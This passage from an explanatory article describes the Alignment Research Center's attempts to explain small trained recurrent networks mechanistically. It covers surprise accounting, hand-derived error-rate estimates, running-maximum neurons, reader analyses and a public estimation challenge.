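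This small mismatch is enough to predict the error rate. It tilts the network's decision boundary away from the line x₀ = x₁ by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each wedge. The network is wrong in the two slivers between the boundary and that line, which together cover about 1/2,048 of a radian out of 2π. Since pairs of Gaussian numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, the error rate should be about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The estimate takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

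The analysis also shows how to improve the network. If each trained weight is replaced with 1 or −1, keeping its sign, Δ equals 2(x₀ − x₁) in all six regions and the network never makes a mistake.

### Counting surprise

An accurate estimate might still leave out much of the reason for the network's success. To measure how much it leaves out, ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a sum:

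$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so ten heads in a row from a fair coin have a surprise of ten bits. The first term measures the surprise of everything in the explanation that works out for no stated reason. The second measures how surprising the behaviour still is given the explanation.

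ARC illustrates this with a logic circuit that has eight on-or-off inputs and always outputs "true". Without an explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have given either answer, which adds one bit per input, for a total of 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds one bit, but an OR gate outputs "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so the total falls to about 107. The gates in the bottom half also exactly negate the top half, so one half or the other is always true. Checking this pattern brings the explanation to 23 bits and leaves nothing else to explain.

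For the network with ten weights, ARC counts three sets of checks:

- the signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four entries of Wʰʰ is larger or smaller than 1 in size (14 bits)
- which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the four outer regions (4 bits)
- the near-equality of a₀ and a₁ in the two wedges, at 11 bits each (22 bits)

The total is about 40 bits. The second set of checks follows from the first, because in each outer region the ratio a₀/a₁ is the size of one entry of Wʰʰ. Counting those checks only once gives 36 bits, which barely changes the conclusion.

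ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that went into choosing the weights. Picking the best of about 1,000 random settings, for example, is ten bits of optimisation. ARC thinks a total surprise of 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, since training probably had to push the coefficients in the wedges close together. But it doesn't measure how much optimisation training did, so the claim of full understanding rests on a judgement that the two figures are similar.

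### Thirty-two weights

The six-region analysis uses brute force, checking every region separately. Larger networks have far more possible combinations of active and inactive neurons. In a network with d neurons, there are two possible combinations at the first number, depending on its sign, and up to 2ᵈ at each later number. Multiplying these counts gives at most 8 combinations for the smallest network, six of which occur, and 512 for the network with four neurons and three numbers. For the network with 16 neurons and ten numbers, the limit is about 4 × 10⁴³. Most of these combinations can't occur, but ARC expects the number of regions to grow exponentially with the number of steps.

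Brute force then fails on both of ARC's measures. It takes more computation than sampling, and its surprise soon exceeds the number of bits in the weights, which is the most optimisation training could have put into them. At 32 bits per weight, the largest of the three networks has 13,824 bits, so even one bit of surprise per region would exceed this limit if the network had more than 13,824 regions.

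For the network with 32 weights, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries. The hand-built network with two neurons has an exact symmetry. Reversing the sign of both inputs and swapping the neurons changes only the sign of Δ, so the results for the regions with positive x₀ also give those for negative x₀. An approximate symmetry lets one calculation replace several similar ones, with a small error. This reduces the number of operations and also the surprise, because the explanation has fewer separate facts to check.

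ARC made two estimates of this network's accuracy, using different symmetries and different amounts of computation. To check they weren't accurate by luck, it added random noise to the weights and averaged the squared error over many noisy versions of the network. On this test, the method roughly matched sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one.

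### Running maximums in the largest network

Even with symmetries, checking regions isn't feasible for the network with 432 weights. ARC looked instead for neurons with a recognisable job, and found five that depend almost entirely on one another and on the input. After rescaling, their main weights are close to 1, −1 or 0. If they had exactly those values, the first two neurons would follow

$$n_2 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2+n_4), \qquad n_4 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(x-n_2-n_4)$$

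where x is the number the network is reading. The sum n₂ + n₄ is then the largest number so far (or zero, if all have been negative). When a new number exceeds it, neuron 4 supplies the difference, and at the next step neuron 2 absorbs it.

Neurons 6, 7 and 1 use this running maximum to calculate other running maxima. The table shows the values all five neurons would hold with idealised weights as the network reads 5, 12, 3 and 9.

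| Neuron | What it holds | 5 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Maximum before the current number | 0 | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | Increase due to the current number | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Maximum so far, minus the current number | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | The same, leaving out the number one step back | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | The same, leaving out the number two steps back | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

These "leave-one-out" maximums are useful because omitting a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest. After the 9, neuron 7 holds 3 but neuron 1 holds 0. So the 12, two steps back, must have been the largest, and without it the maximum is 9.

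ARC extended this idea into a hand-built network that calculates all ten leave-one-out maximums and is right 99 per cent of the time. That network needs 22 hidden neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network can't be a slightly noisy copy of it. ARC hasn't found counterparts in the hand-built network for most of the trained neurons. It isolated five of them, but their weights are only approximately 1, −1 or 0, and the approximation has a larger effect on the more complex neurons. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, which makes them harder to isolate.

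*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* narrows a similar gap in networks for modular addition by building some of its idealised networks from parameters extracted from trained ones. Doing the same here would require knowing what those parameters do in the remaining 11 neurons.

An account of five neurons doesn't show how often the network is right. A mechanistic estimate made before any analysis could put its accuracy at 10 per cent, because there are ten positions to choose from, but this is 85 percentage points too low. Sampling gives a much better estimate with little computation. One run takes about 5,800 operations, so 100 runs take fewer than 600,000 and typically give the accuracy to within about 2 points.

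ARC therefore set a public challenge to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling on this network using the same amount of computation. As before, the test averages over noisy versions of the weights. ARC also supplies five more trained networks with the same architecture, and a good method should work on those too.

### What readers found

Two readers posted analyses in the comments on *AlgZoo*. The first studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8, and fitted a formula to the signal that each receives from the previous state:

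$$(W^{hh}h_t)_n \approx a_n(\delta)\,M_t + b_n(\delta)\,\max(S_t, 0)$$

Here M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and δ is how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounts for 99.2 per cent of the variation overall, but only about 95 per cent in some subsets. For neurons 1, 6 and 7, it agrees with ARC's account, since a leave-one-out maximum equals S if the omitted number was the largest and M otherwise. The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this behaviour, hadn't examined most of the other neurons, and didn't know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

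In the second and longer analysis, Martin Keane found that disabling almost any neuron badly reduces accuracy, so the dense neurons are not just leftovers from training. He also set every number except the two largest to zero, which made the network's behaviour easier to see and raised its accuracy to 100 per cent.

On these simplified lists, the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network keeps reading, and the output matrix converts its angle into a position. This "phase wheel" is nearly the same whichever of the two numbers comes first. A second signal, about a quarter as large, encodes their order, which lets the network pick the second-largest number instead of the largest.

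Someone replied asking whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate of accuracy by deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them in the activations. He then worked out which neurons are active at each step. After a large number, this sequence is fairly stable. Once it is known, each step is an ordinary matrix multiplication, so the remaining steps combine into a single matrix, which differs for each of the 90 ways to place the two largest numbers in the list. Three directions in the hidden state account for 94 to 98 per cent of the variation in the scores when the largest number comes first, and one direction accounts for 87 to 93 per cent when it comes second.

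Keane wasn't sure that his explanation met the brief, and it doesn't yet give an estimate of the network's accuracy. His formula for the final state includes only the two largest numbers, and the network makes no mistakes on lists with only those two. Its 4.7 per cent error rate on ordinary lists must therefore come from the other eight numbers. He has explained much of why the network works, but estimating its accuracy also requires explaining when it fails.

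No published method appears to have met the challenge by October 2026. ARC's later paper on wide feedforward networks covers only random weights. ARC has since launched a contest with the company AIcrowd, the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, which is also limited to random weights.

### Why the explanations stop short

The 432-weight network solves a simple task, and several people have found recognisable structure in it, so it is neither arbitrary nor random. They may lack a full explanation because the standard for one is too strict. Many people who asked how the network works would be satisfied to hear that it keeps running maximums and encodes positions as angles, and this description could help them guess what a change to the network would do.

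ARC's standard is less strict than it sounds. The explanation doesn't have to be readable or amount to a proof. Mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros because they treat the digits as random until someone points out a pattern, and ARC allows this kind of reasoning. ARC also considers matching sampling easier than full understanding, but nobody has managed even that for this network. The strictness of the standard explains why partial accounts don't count as full ones, but not why nobody can use them to calculate the network's accuracy to within a few points.

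Another possibility is that parts of the network have no account shorter than their weights. Training might have settled on a compact tangle of connections that happens to work, and Wolfram suspects the same of his rule arrays. The evidence is that nearly every neuron matters and that the readable hand-built version needs six more neurons. However, failing to find a short account is weak evidence that none exists, especially since networks tend to learn simple functions.

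Surprise accounting would also allow some irreducible detail. If a network memorises facts, ARC accepts a lookup table as the explanation, provided no other explanation has a lower total surprise. An explanation of the 432-weight network could therefore include arbitrary details from training, up to the 13,824 bits in its weights. The hard part would be calculating the accuracy from those details with no more computation than sampling needs.

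A lack of suitable methods seems the most likely reason that the network has not been fully explained. It has too many regions to check one by one, but its 16 neurons are too few for small effects to average out reliably, as they do in wide random networks. It is also recurrent, applying the same weights at every step. ARC has no method that matches sampling even for random recurrent networks, and expects them to be much harder than feedforward ones because reusing weights makes interesting structure more likely to arise by chance.

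The number of weights is probably not the main obstacle. The transformer that finds the largest of four numbers has 8,320 weights, 19 times as many as the recurrent network, but it combines its inputs in a single attention step. ARC reports that Gabriel Wu estimated the transformer's accuracy by approximating the error terms that the proofs had to bound, and got much closer to the true figure than the proofs did. But in the recurrent network, an approximation error can pass through up to nine more steps.

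This view would be stronger if someone had analysed the other networks with the same architecture. ARC thinks the version in its standard collection is probably fairly similar but hasn't checked. If the dense neurons do the same job after every training run, they presumably have a common explanation that researchers haven't found yet. More of what they do may be an accident of training if their job varies between runs.
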